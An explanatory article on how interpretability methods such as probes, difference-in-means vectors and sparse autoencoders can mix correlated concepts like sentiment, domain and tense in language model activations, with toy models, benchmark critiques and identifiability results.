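# Separating correlated concepts such as sentiment, domain and tense in the representations of language models

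## What does it mean to separate sentiment, domain and tense inside a model?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and interpretability is the study of what the network computes to make that prediction. Much of this research looks for concepts, which are properties of a text, such as its sentiment, domain (subject area) or tense, that may be recognisable in the network's internal numbers. These properties rarely vary independently in ordinary writing. For example, most novels are in the past tense, and few restaurant reviews are neutral. A researcher who finds a number that rises with positive sentiment may therefore have found positive sentiment alone, or a blend of sentiment and whatever usually comes with it. Separating correlated concepts means telling these cases apart and, where the aim is to control the output, changing one concept without changing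 the others.

The running example is "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings." It comes from a dataset that Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated from a grammar for *From Isolation to Entanglement*, so that each sentence has four known labels. This one is labeled active voice, present tense, science domain and positive sentiment. Voice and tense each have two possible values, sentiment has three (positive, neutral, negative) and domain has four (news, science, fantasy, other). A concept is the whole property, such as sentiment, not one of its values, such as positive. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, formally define a concept as the set of possible outcomes of a random variable. In practice, most methods handle one value at a time as a yes-or-no label (positive or not, science or not).

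### From a sentence to a direction

The model cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists in turn, drawing on the surrounding tokens. A token's list at a given layer is its activation, written h below. In Pythia-70M, a small open model that Mueller and colleagues use, h has 512 entries. Each token has its own activation, so to get a single vector for the sentence, researchers either use one token's activation or pool the activations of all tokens.

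A single entry of h usually has no clear meaning of its own, because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from this problem. One proposed cause is superposition. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can represent many more properties if their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes little interference as long as few of the properties are present at once.

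Underneath most of the methods lies the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give the version that goes with superposition, in which an activation is a weighted sum (the letters here are adapted):

h = b + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each v is a direction, and each x is how strongly the corresponding property is present. If this decomposition is right, the example sentence has large x values for positive, science, present and active, and values near zero for past and fantasy.

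There is decent evidence that language models represent sentiment, tense and domain as directions in their activations. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) found a single direction with positive words at one end and negative words at the other. Removing it from a model that was classifying movie reviews eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) found separate clusters for past, present and future in two models of seven and eight billion parameters. The tense direction was almost perpendicular to the one for aspect (whether an action is ongoing, completed and so on), with a cosine of 0.02 between them. Domain has had less attention, but *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) derived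 vectors from fantasy, science fiction and sports texts, and the words closest to the fantasy vector included "enchanted" and "mystical".

The linear representation hypothesis does not hold in general. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. They conclude that a claim that a property is represented linearly can be tested only once it specifies the model, layer, property and dataset. The choice of property made a large difference in a network that plays the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained on its activations to tell black discs from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when the discs were labelled "mine" and "yours" instead.

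### Reading a concept out of an activation

A featurizer is any method that turns h into quantities that are easier to interpret, and each quantity it puts out is a feature. The simplest featurizer is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations with known labels. For positive sentiment a logistic-regression probe computes

p(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the probability comes out high for positive sentences and low for the rest. The feature is the number w·h + b. For the example sentence, good probes for positive, science, present and active should all give high values.

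A difference-in-means vector needs no training at all. One averages the activations of the positive texts, averages those of the negative texts, and subtracts:

v = mean(h over positive texts) − mean(h over negative texts)

Tigges and colleagues compared the two methods on templated movie reviews in the first layer of GPT-2 small, and the directions nearly coincided, with a cosine of 0.99. This agreement is only limited evidence that the directions are right, because both methods learn from the same contrast. If another property also differs between the two groups of texts, the recovered direction can include it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that this can happen even for concepts that have a direction of their own. There may also be more than one right answer. Naowarat and colleagues used two methods to estimate which part of the activation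 space holds gender in the language model BERT. Both estimates kept all the information about gender that a linear classifier could get from the full activation, but one of them, built from the weights of a logistic regression, also left much of the same information outside.

Probes and mean differences both require someone to say beforehand which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without labels. It has two halves. The encoder maps the activation to a feature vector f, normally longer than h, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from f:

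f = ReLU(W h + b)

ĥ = V f + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of W detects one feature, and each column of V is the direction which that feature contributes to the rebuilt activation. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the true activation and the rebuilt one. The second, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the sizes of all the features multiplied by a constant λ. Every active feature adds to this penalty, so the solution with the lowest total loss explains each activation with a few features. Researchers hope these few are the x's of the weighted sum above.

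This loss has no term for sentiment or tense, so researchers find out what a feature stands for after training, by looking at the texts that activate it. Cunningham and colleagues found one feature that responds to apostrophes and another that responds to words beginning with "w". Mueller and colleagues have labels, so for each concept value they pick the feature that correlates with it most strongly. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, also point to evidence that the same autoencoder, trained on the same data from different random starting points, can learn very different features. The problem of identifiability is whether a method can be guaranteed to recover the true concepts.

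### Changing a concept while the model runs

Steering is an intervention on the activation during a run. The model's weights stay as they are, which is what sets it apart from further training, as *From Weights to Activations* (2026) stresses. In its plainest form one adds a multiple of a direction,

h′ = h + αv

and lets the remaining layers carry on from h′. Tigges and colleagues gave a model the opening of a glowing film review and added larger and larger negative multiples of the sentiment direction. The continuations turned steadily more hostile and stayed mostly coherent.

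With an autoencoder one sets a feature to a chosen value and decodes. Mueller and colleagues set it to α times mᵢ, the largest value that feature i takes on the training data, with α = 5 in their main experiment. They then add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that its errors do not pass for effects of steering. With a linear decoder this amounts to

h′ = h + (α·mᵢ − fᵢ)vᵢ

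where vᵢ is column i of V. It is again the addition of a direction.

Yao and colleagues explain that a probe's weights w, which describe a measurement, are a different kind of object from a steering vector v, which describes a movement, although both are lists of 512 numbers. Suppose an engineer rewrites the model so that the first entry of every activation is ten times larger, and adjusts the next layer so that the model's output stays the same. The steering vector's first entry must now be ten times larger to produce the same effect, while the probe's first weight must be ten times smaller to give the same reading. Converting either object into the other therefore requires an extra assumption about how to measure lengths and angles in the space.

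A successful probe shows that a concept can be read from the activation, but not that later layers use it. Showing that they use it requires an intervention. Lee and colleagues call the first claim representation formation and the second representation use, and they criticize the literature for often conflating them.

### Building separation in, or looking for it afterwards

Before today's language models, researchers in disentangled representation learning tried to build networks that kept each concept in its own internal dimension from the start. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, did this for sentiment and tense. Their model generated sentences of up to 15 words from a structured code, with one slot for each of the two attributes, and an unstructured code for everything else. During training, classifiers checked that the sentences matched the attribute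 slots. No corpus had labels for both concepts, so the model learned sentiment from one source and tense from another, a list of 5,250 labelled words and phrases. A further constraint required that the unstructured code be recoverable from the finished sentence. With this constraint, flipping the sentiment slot turned "the film is strictly routine!" into "the film is full of imagination." Without it, the subject could change along with the sentiment, as when "the acting is bad." became "the movie is so much fun." Even the constrained model sometimes changed things other than the intended attribute. Later work such as *Control, Generate, Augment* (2020) kept the same division between attributes and remaining content.

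Interpretability researchers, by contrast, study a network already trained to predict text, and nothing in that training rewarded it for keeping sentiment separate from domain. Mueller and colleagues draw this contrast and use the older field's measures to test what probes and autoencoders recover from trained models.

### Three kinds of mixing

When people say that two concepts are mixed up, they may mean that the concepts are correlated in the data, that a feature responds to both, or that an intervention changes both. "Entanglement" can refer to either of the last two, so it helps to specify which is meant each time. A toy model shows that any of the three can occur alone. Its activation has two entries, s and d, where s is +1 for positive and −1 for negative text, and d is +1 for science and −1 for any other domain. Unless stated otherwise, the later layers take sentiment from s and domain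 from d.

Suppose a model represents each sentence as (s, d), where s is 1 for positive sentiment and −1 for negative, and d is 1 for science and −1 for anything else. Of 100 sentences, 45 are positive and about science, 45 are negative and about something else, and the other two combinations have 5 each, so the correlation between positive sentiment and science is 0.8. A feature that equals s still responds only to sentiment, because changing a sentence's domain doesn't change s, and raising s changes only the sentiment of the output. The correlation is entirely in the sample, but it can affect tools built from that sample. The difference-in-means vector for sentiment is (2, 1.6), so steering with it pushes the output towards science almost as strongly as towards positive sentiment.

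Now suppose that all four combinations of sentiment (s) and domain (d) are equally common, so the two are uncorrelated, and that an autoencoder has a feature whose encoder computes s + d. The feature detects sentiment poorly because it also responds to domain, and it is strongest on positive science text. But its decoder direction may be (1, 0), in which case steering with it changes only sentiment.

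An intervention can be **mixed** even when the data are balanced and the feature reads only s and writes only to s. The later layers might classify a text as science whenever d + 0.5s is above zero. On ordinary text, s and d are always +1 or −1, so the sum always has the same sign as d and the classification is correct. But steering s to 5 gives a negative fantasy sentence, with d = −1, a score of −1 + 2.5 = 1.5, and the model classifies it as science. Checking the data for correlations and the feature for faults would not have revealed this problem.

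Real models can behave similarly. Klerings and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for a random sentence and got a present-tense sentence about the sun shining brightly in the sky. When they steered the model towards the present tense, the topic changed to a 25-year-old man studying at an American university.

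## Why can a test of one concept at a time miss entanglement?

A dataset might contain 1,000 sentences, half of them positive and half about science, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two labels. Then 475 sentences are both positive and about science, 475 are neither, and the two mixed groups have only 25 each. A "sentiment" probe that has learned nothing about sentiment, and outputs "positive" whenever a sentence is about science, gets 950 of the 1,000 right. In general, two balanced yes-or-no labels with correlation ρ agree with probability (1 + ρ)/2, which is 95% here. On sentences where all four combinations are equally common, the same probe scores 50%. A researcher who tests it on more sentences from the same source, with labels for sentiment only, will see 95% accuracy and have no way to discover this drop.

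Testing on balanced sentences would expose this probe, but it can miss a milder fault. Suppose a probe outputs s + 0.5d, where s is sentiment and d is science, each 1 or −1, as in the earlier toy model. The four possible outputs are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The sign always matches the sentiment, so the probe classifies every sentence correctly on both correlated and balanced data. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) uses a similar example to show that a pure score and a mixed one can both be perfect by the usual measure.

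Detecting the mixture requires changing the domain while holding sentiment fixed. The output then moves by 1, compared with 2 when only the sentiment changes. The probe's leakage ratio is the first change divided by the second, which is 0.5 here.

### How a correlation gets into a direction

A small model shows where such mixtures come from. Let the activation be

h = s·a + d·b + noise

where a and b are perpendicular directions of length 1 and the noise has variance σ² in every direction. Both concepts are balanced, and their correlation is ρ. The network in this example keeps sentiment and domain perfectly separate, so any mixing must come from the method that looks for them.

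The difference in means is the easier case. Among positive texts the average of s is 1 and the average of d is ρ. Among the others the averages are −1 and −ρ. Subtracting gives

v = 2(a + ρb)

and the leakage ratio is ρ. (The vector (2, 1.6) in the earlier toy example is this formula with ρ = 0.8.) Collecting more text of the same kind does not help, because the sample size does not appear in the formula.

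A linear discriminant is a classifier that corrects the difference in means for how much the activations vary within each group. Among the positive texts s is constant, so the only variation along a is noise, with variance σ². Along b there is the same noise, plus whatever variation in domain remains once the sentiment is known, which has variance 1 − ρ². The discriminant divides each component of the mean difference by its variance:

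w ∝ a/σ² + ρb/(1 − ρ² + σ²)

leakage ratio = ρσ²/(1 − ρ² + σ²)

When the noise is small, the correction works well for most values of ρ. With σ² = 0.1, the leakage ratio is 0.06 at ρ = 0.5, 0.17 at ρ = 0.8 and 0.31 at ρ = 0.9. It then rises steeply to 1 at ρ = 1. The discriminant depends on texts where sentiment and domain disagree, because only these texts show that domain is a poor predictor of sentiment. As ρ approaches 1, these texts disappear, and b becomes as good a predictor of sentiment as a.

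These are the results for four probes in the same model, with σ² = 0.1 and, for the two trained ones, a correlation of 0.9 in the training data:

| Probe | Leakage ratio | Accuracy at ρ = 0.9 | Accuracy on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction only (a) | 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Linear discriminant | 0.31 | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Difference in means | 0.90 | 98.0% | 79.6% |
| Domain direction only (b) | no response to sentiment | 94.9% | 50.0% |

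The discriminant responds to domain almost a third as strongly as it responds to sentiment, yet it loses less than one percentage point of accuracy on balanced data.

This model is only an illustration, since real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, uneven noise and more than two concepts. The sudden failure also depends on low noise. With σ² = 1, the leakage ratio climbs fairly steadily, reaching 0.29 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.76 at ρ = 0.9. Still, the model predicts that where a concept is easy to read from the activations, trained probes should keep working over a wide range of correlations and then fail abruptly, while differences in means should get worse as soon as the concepts are correlated.

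In the model, vectors for correlated concepts also look alike even if the network represents the concepts in perpendicular directions. The difference in means for domain is 2(b + ρa), and its cosine with the vector for sentiment is 2ρ/(1 + ρ²), which is 0.8 when ρ is 0.5. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, saw this pattern in image classifiers. They computed a direction for each of 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities, one attribute at a time. Attributes that often occur together, such as smiling and a slightly open mouth, got similar directions, and steering an image towards "necktie" could add a moustache. Their results don't show how much of the similarity was already in the network and how much came from the photographs.

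### What probing studies found

Doubts about probe accuracy predate the current interest in sparse autoencoders. In one early study, *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from these encoders' sentence vectors with 78–83% accuracy, about the same as for encoders trained on ordinary data. Much of this information came from the encoders' pretrained word vectors. With random word vectors instead, accuracy dropped to 60–63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

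The experiment shows that a network can encode information about tense that its task does not require. It does not show that the tense probes detected something other than tense, though Ravichander and colleagues warn that a probe can only establish that some property correlated with the target is present.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved something stronger. One might expect a probe to use a correlated concept only when this improves its accuracy. They showed that it can do so even when the target concept's own features are enough for a perfect score. Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. (Logistic regression approaches the same solution if the classes are separable and training continues long enough.)

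For example, suppose that positive science texts have (sentiment, domain) coordinates of (1, 1) and that positive texts on other subjects lie at (2, −1). Texts that are not positive lie at the mirror images, (−1, −1) and (−2, 1). A boundary based on sentiment alone has a margin of 1. Giving domain half as much weight as sentiment raises the margin to 1.34. Both boundaries classify every text correctly, but training selects the mixed one, because the texts closest to the sentiment-only boundary are those where domain and sentiment agree. The margins don't depend on the size of each group, so equal numbers of all four kinds of text would not prevent this.

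Kumar and colleagues then tested a method that removes a concept from a network by repeatedly training a probe for it and deleting the probe's direction from the activations. They applied it to classifiers they had trained to ignore the concept, so removing only that concept should not have lowered their accuracy. In a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the concept was the presence of negation words. Removing it reduced the classifier to guessing at every level of correlation they tried except zero. On two sets of tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. A researcher who took these drops as evidence that the classifiers had relied on negation, gender or race would have been wrong.

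Later work has measured how much of a probe's accuracy can come from something other than the concept it is meant to detect. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a probe for each of 148 objects in photographs, collected images that the probe wrongly accepted, and trained a second probe with only these mistakes as positive examples. The second "horse" probe therefore had no pictures of horses among its positive examples. On average, the second probes still detected the real objects with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first. The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions, with a mean cosine of 0.62. Each probe had only 50 positive and 50 negative training images, which probably made the probes more likely to rely on shortcuts than they would be with more data. Lie detectors for language models have a similar weakness. In *Stress-Testing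 LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that each of eight earlier probes failed at least one test that separated truth from a property that usually accompanies it.

The most direct evidence for language models comes from Klein, who compared probes and other linear readouts of equal accuracy in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one experiment, the readouts targeted a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the service, which matched the reviewer's opinion of the food in 90% of the training texts (a correlation of 0.8). Klein then used pairs of reviews that differed in the opinion of the food but not in that of the service. Among readouts statistically tied with the best, changing the food opinion moved the "service" score by 54–83% of the gap between good and bad service for Qwen, and by 25–63% for Gemma. These figures are based on only the 86 pairs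 that both of the language models used as judges accepted.

The experiment on biographies was larger, with 1,451 accepted edits. The readouts distinguished surgeons from nurses almost perfectly, but changing the person's gender still moved the scores of Qwen's tied readouts by 9–42% of the gap between the occupations. Choosing the most accurate readout would not have reliably avoided this, because the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity to the other concept ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across Klein's settings.

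The selection of training texts can also make a probe mix concepts that are barely correlated in ordinary language. Klein tested this with Amazon reviews, where references to the writer ("I", "my") are about as frequent in negative reviews (66%) as in positive ones (68%). When Klein selected training reviews so that such references went with negative sentiment 90% of the time, adding or removing one shifted the sentiment scores of Qwen's tied readouts by 11–22% of the gap. Balanced training data removed most of the effect, and the net shift for near-best readouts was then at most 8% in the Amazon and biography experiments.

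Balancing the training data helped less with the restaurant reviews, where changing the food opinion still moved the service scores of near-best readouts of Qwen by 2–28%. One reason is that the two directions overlap, with a cosine between 0.65 and 0.83, whereas the simple model above assumed they were perpendicular. If a and b have cosine c and the data are balanced, the difference in means is 2a and its leakage ratio is c. The discriminant's ratio is cσ²/(1 − c² + σ²), the earlier formula with c in place of ρ. An overlap between directions therefore has the same effect as a correlation in the data, and the discriminant again corrects most of it if the noise is low. This fits Klein's results, in which the overlap roughly predicted how far differences in means responded to food, with an average error of 0.11, while logistic-regression probes were much less affected.

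### What AxBench and MIB measure

Two widely used benchmarks for interpretability methods mostly check one concept at a time. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tests both detection and steering. For detection, each text has a single label that marks one concept as present or absent. The score is AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

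Differences in means scored highest, at 0.942, and linear probes scored 0.940. But a classifier that only counts words, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues say that it benefits from statistical biases in machine-written text, and the way they built the dataset suggests some of these biases. One language model wrote the training texts with the concept, while the model under study wrote those without it. The texts with the concept also came from a genre chosen to suit it, and the others from a mixture of prose, code and mathematics. A method could therefore succeed partly by recognising which model wrote a text or what genre it belongs to. The test set includes harder negative examples that use a related word in a different sense. These make word matching less effective, but they do not vary sentiment, tense or domain independently of the target.

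For steering, a language model grades each output from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it is relevant to the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so it is zero if any grade is zero. A side effect that ruins the answer therefore lowers the score, but one that only changes another property of the answer does not. The change of topic in the earlier present-tense example would probably not lower the score, since the new sentence was in the right tense and the instruction was only to write a random sentence.

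AxBench is best known for the poor results of sparse autoencoders, which scored 0.695 on detection and trailed simple baselines on steering. That ranking is no longer secure, because Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got sparse autoencoders close to LoRA, a common finetuning method, by using supervision to select and label the features. But the benchmark's steering score still has no term for other concepts.

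The second benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes a test of whether a method has found the features that hold a particular variable in a computation. For example, adding 17 and 25 involves carrying a 1, because the units add up to more than 9. The test runs the model on this sum but replaces the supposed "carry" features with their values from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If these are the right features and the model does carry the 1, its answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the expected output.

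This is a stricter test than AxBench's, and in places it separates two variables. In the multiple-choice tasks, one variable is the position of the correct answer and the other is the letter that stands for it. Some swaps change both, and they are chosen so that the expected output depends on which variable the features hold. A method that mixed the two would give the wrong answer. But these variables are steps in solving a particular task, and the benchmark has no labels for properties such as sentiment or tense. A high score for the carry features doesn't show whether replacing them would also alter, for example, the tone of a longer answer. In their later study of sentiment, domain, voice and tense, Mueller and colleagues criticise both benchmarks for evaluating steering one concept at a time.

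### What a test has to contain

Each text needs labels for several concepts, because some measures of entanglement can't be computed without them. Naowarat and colleagues define four measures for a part of the activation space that is supposed to hold a concept such as gender. Retention is how well a classifier can predict gender from inside that part, and leakage (in a different sense from the ratio above) is how well it can predict gender from what lies outside. The other two measures involve a second concept, such as profession. Purity is how badly a classifier predicts profession from inside the gender part, and interference is how badly it predicts profession after the gender part is removed. Someone with only gender labels can compute retention and leakage, but not purity or interference.

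The test texts must also break the correlation. If sentiment and domain have a correlation of 0.9, even a perfect sentiment probe predicts domain with 95% accuracy, so predicting domain well does not show that the probe mixes the two. Testing only on texts where the two disagree does not solve the problem. Klein points out that on such texts a score equal to −d, where d is the domain label, ranks sentiment perfectly, although its only information about sentiment comes from the reversed correlation. A fair test needs all four combinations of sentiment and domain, either in equal numbers or weighted to count equally.

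Finally, the test has to measure what happens to concepts other than the target. Mueller and colleagues require each probe to be accurate on its own concept and at chance on all the others, which their four-label dataset allows them to check. This would rule out a probe that responds only to domain, but the probe with output s + 0.5d would pass. On balanced data, its yes-or-no predictions match sentiment every time and domain exactly half the time. Domain changes only the size of the output, so detecting its influence requires comparing outputs for science texts and other texts with the same sentiment, or editing a text's domain and measuring how far the output moves.

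The equivalent test for steering changes one concept and measures all the others in the output, as the RAVEL benchmark does for attributes of entities. Measurements on unsteered text cannot replace this test, as the earlier example of steering s to 5 showed.

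## When can correlated concepts be told apart at all?

A test with all four combinations of sentiment and domain can show that a probe has mixed the two concepts, but not whether another method could have kept them apart. That depends on the data and on the assumptions one makes about the data. A method is identifiable if, given enough data, it provably recovers the true concepts up to harmless differences. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) counts differences of order and scale as harmless, so it doesn't matter whether sentiment is feature 3 or feature 40, or whether its values run from −1 to 1 or from −10 to 10.

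Squires and Ravikumar define identifiability by comparing possible explanations of the data. An explanation consists of a distribution of concepts and a rule that turns concepts into activations. The concepts are identifiable if any two allowed explanations that produce the same distribution of activations also agree on the concepts, apart from the harmless differences. The definition compares complete distributions, which one could know only from unlimited data, so if identifiability fails, more data of the same kind will not help. Identifying the concepts then requires a different kind of data or stronger assumptions about which explanations to allow.

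### Why a linear mixture is not enough for steering

Without noise, the activation in the earlier toy model is h = s·a + d·b. An autoencoder with two features and no sparsity penalty could learn the sentiment direction a and the domain direction b, with s and d as its features. It could equally well learn the directions a + b and a − b, because

(s + d)/2 · (a + b) + (s − d)/2 · (a − b) = s·a + d·b

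Both solutions reconstruct every activation perfectly, and so does any other invertible mixture of the two concepts. A method has linear identifiability if it guarantees that its features are an invertible linear mixture of the true concepts. This guarantee is weaker than recovering the concepts up to order and scale.

The weaker guarantee is often enough for reading concepts. Adding the two mixed features gives s, and subtracting them gives d, so a linear probe on these features would work perfectly. Steering is different, because adding a + b to an activation raises sentiment and domain together. In general, if L is the matrix that describes the mixture and vⱼ is the true direction of concept j, the direction that the method finds for its feature k is

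L₁ₖv₁ + L₂ₖv₂ + L₃ₖv₃ + …

A step along a direction that mixes several concepts can change all of them at once. Joshi and colleagues point out that separating the concepts requires, for each one, extra pairs of texts that differ only in that concept. An unsupervised method should make collecting such pairs unnecessary.

Linear recovery is also much easier to achieve. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, studied networks that learn to classify data generated from known hidden variables. They proved that the best possible network represents the variables that matter for the labels up to a linear mixture, if it has at least as many dimensions as such variables. With fewer dimensions, even linear recovery generally fails. In their simulations with enough dimensions, every combination of data and network reached near-perfect linear recovery, but only the combination of sparse, non-negative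 variables and a network restricted to non-negative outputs converged to one variable per neuron.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

The ambiguity between (a, b) and (a + b, a − b) is an old problem in statistics. If two concepts are independent and follow normal distributions with the same variance, then their sum and difference are also independent and normal, so we cannot tell from the data which pair is the real one. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, review the classical solution, which is to assume that at most one of the concepts is normally distributed. Independent component analysis (ICA) can then recover independent concepts from a linear mixture. But a method that looks for independent features cannot return sentiment and domain if the two are correlated in the data.

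Without linearity, even independence is not enough to tell concepts apart. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) recounts a 1999 result by Hyvärinen and Pajunen that, for any two random variables x₁ and x₂, one can construct a function of both that is independent of x₁. For continuous variables, one such function is the percentile of x₂ among all cases with the same x₁. This percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 100 whatever x₁ is, so knowing x₁ does not help predict it. Any observed quantity, such as a single entry of h, could therefore be mistaken for one of the independent concepts behind the data.

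Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general impossibility theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. If the true concepts are independent, there are infinitely many ways to scramble them so that each new variable depends on all the old ones but the distribution stays exactly the same. A model of the world built on the original concepts and one built on the scrambled concepts can then produce identical data, so a method that separates the concepts of one model must mix those of the other.

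Their proof covers only independent concepts, though they expect a similar result for dependent ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem holds even with infinite data, but that it does not account for structure that real data may have. The theorem shows that concepts cannot be separated without assumptions, but not which assumptions are enough.

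Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods designed to separate concepts. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to tell, without labels, which models had separated the concepts well.

### Perfect and imperfect correlation

If every positive text is about science and no other text is, then s always equals d, and h = s·(a + b). The activations contain only the sum of the two directions. Splitting that sum into a and b fits the data no better than splitting it into 2a and b − a. Labels would not help, because the sentiment and domain labels would be identical.

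If the correlation is below 1, the two concepts can be told apart, at least in principle. Positive science texts then have a mean activation of a + b, and positive texts on other subjects have a mean of a − b. Half the sum of these means is a, the effect of sentiment, and half their difference is b, the effect of domain. A regression of the activations on both labels estimates a and b from all of the texts. Its error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, whereas the leakage in the simple difference in means, which uses only the sentiment labels, does not.

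Strong correlation still makes the estimates less precise. Their variance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be for uncorrelated concepts, so the same precision takes about 5 times as many texts at ρ = 0.9 and 50 times as many at ρ = 0.99.

### Learning from the differences between texts

Joshi and colleagues developed the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) to separate concepts without labels. It learns from pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts, but not in all of them. In their example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", the general description, colour and texture change, while the shape and object stay the same.

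For each pair one computes the activations h₁ and h₂ and subtracts them:

δ = h₂ − h₁

If concepts are linear directions, everything that the two texts share cancels out in δ, so only the concepts that vary within pairs contribute to it. A language may have far more concepts than an activation has dimensions, which would make it impossible to recover all of them from h, but the concepts that vary within pairs may be few enough to recover from δ.

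The SSAE encodes this difference and then rebuilds it:

f = W(δ − c) + b

δ̂ = V f + c

Here W, V, b and c are learned weights and constants, as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. There is no ReLU, so features can be negative, which allows one feature to represent both rises and falls in sentiment. Training minimises the average of ‖δ − δ̂‖² while keeping the average number of non-zero entries in f at or below β. Gradient-based training can't use a count of non-zero entries, so in practice Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of the entries' absolute values instead.

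Their theory rests on four assumptions:

1. Activations are a linear function of the concepts.
2. The directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. There can therefore be no more varying concepts than dimensions.
3. The changes in the data span all the varying concepts. This would fail if, for example, domain always changed by exactly twice as much as sentiment.
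4. The changes are diverse. For each concept, the pairs in which it stays the same must between them include changes in all the other concepts, which Joshi and colleagues call sufficient support variability. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously.

Their first proposition is that under assumptions 1 to 3, an SSAE without the sparsity limit recovers the concept changes up to an invertible linear mixture. The second adds assumption 4 and sets β to the true average number of concepts that change in a pair. The SSAE then recovers the changes up to order and scale, and each column of V is a steering vector for a single concept. The columns are unlabeled, so a user has to steer with each one and see what changes in the output.

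### Why sparsity rules out mixtures

Suppose that a third of the pairs change only sentiment (s), a third change only domain (d) and a third change both. If the features match the true concepts, an average of 4/3 features change per pair. The mixed features (s + d)/2 and (s − d)/2 both change in every pair, so the average is 2. Mixing only one feature, by using s and s + d, gives 5/3. Setting β, the upper limit on this average, to 4/3 rules out both mixtures.

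The general proof uses the same idea. A feature that combines several concepts is non-zero whenever any of them changes, unless the changes cancel exactly, which has probability zero if they vary continuously. Each feature can be matched with one of the concepts it contains, so it is non-zero at least as often as that concept changes. To stay within the limit, the feature matched with sentiment must be zero in every pair where sentiment stays the same. Some of these pairs change domain, so the feature cannot contain domain.

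With only sentiment and domain, sufficient support variability requires some pairs of texts that differ in sentiment alone and some that differ in domain alone. The two concepts can still be strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, about 45% of random pairs differ in both concepts, 45% differ in neither, and just under 5% differ in each concept alone. The condition can hold even if one of the four combinations is missing. If there are no negative science texts, for example, pairs of positive texts can still differ in domain alone, and pairs of non-science texts can differ in sentiment alone. The condition fails only if at least one concept never differs without the other.

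Three concepts, such as sentiment, domain and tense, can be told apart even if no pair of texts changes only one of them. It is enough to have pairs that change sentiment and domain, pairs that change sentiment and tense, and pairs that change domain and tense.

The continuity requirement is harder to meet, because tense has two values in the running example and sentiment has three. Joshi and colleagues note that changes with finitely many values violate their assumption, although a weaker, more technical condition is also enough. In the toy model, discrete values can make changes sparser in the mixed features than in the true concepts. If s and d are always 1 or −1 and both change, the changes are equal or opposite, so either (s + d)/2 or (s − d)/2 stays the same. Describing the change then takes one non-zero entry with the mixed features, instead of the two needed with the true concepts.

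As a result, the mixture is sparser than the true concepts whenever more pairs change both concepts than change just one. With random pairing, this happens once the correlation exceeds 0.58. Actual training limits absolute values instead of counts, which lowers the threshold to 0.41 if a and b are perpendicular and all decoder directions have length 1. In the example with equal thirds, the true concepts remain sparser by both measures, so the choice of pairs can matter as much as the choice of method.

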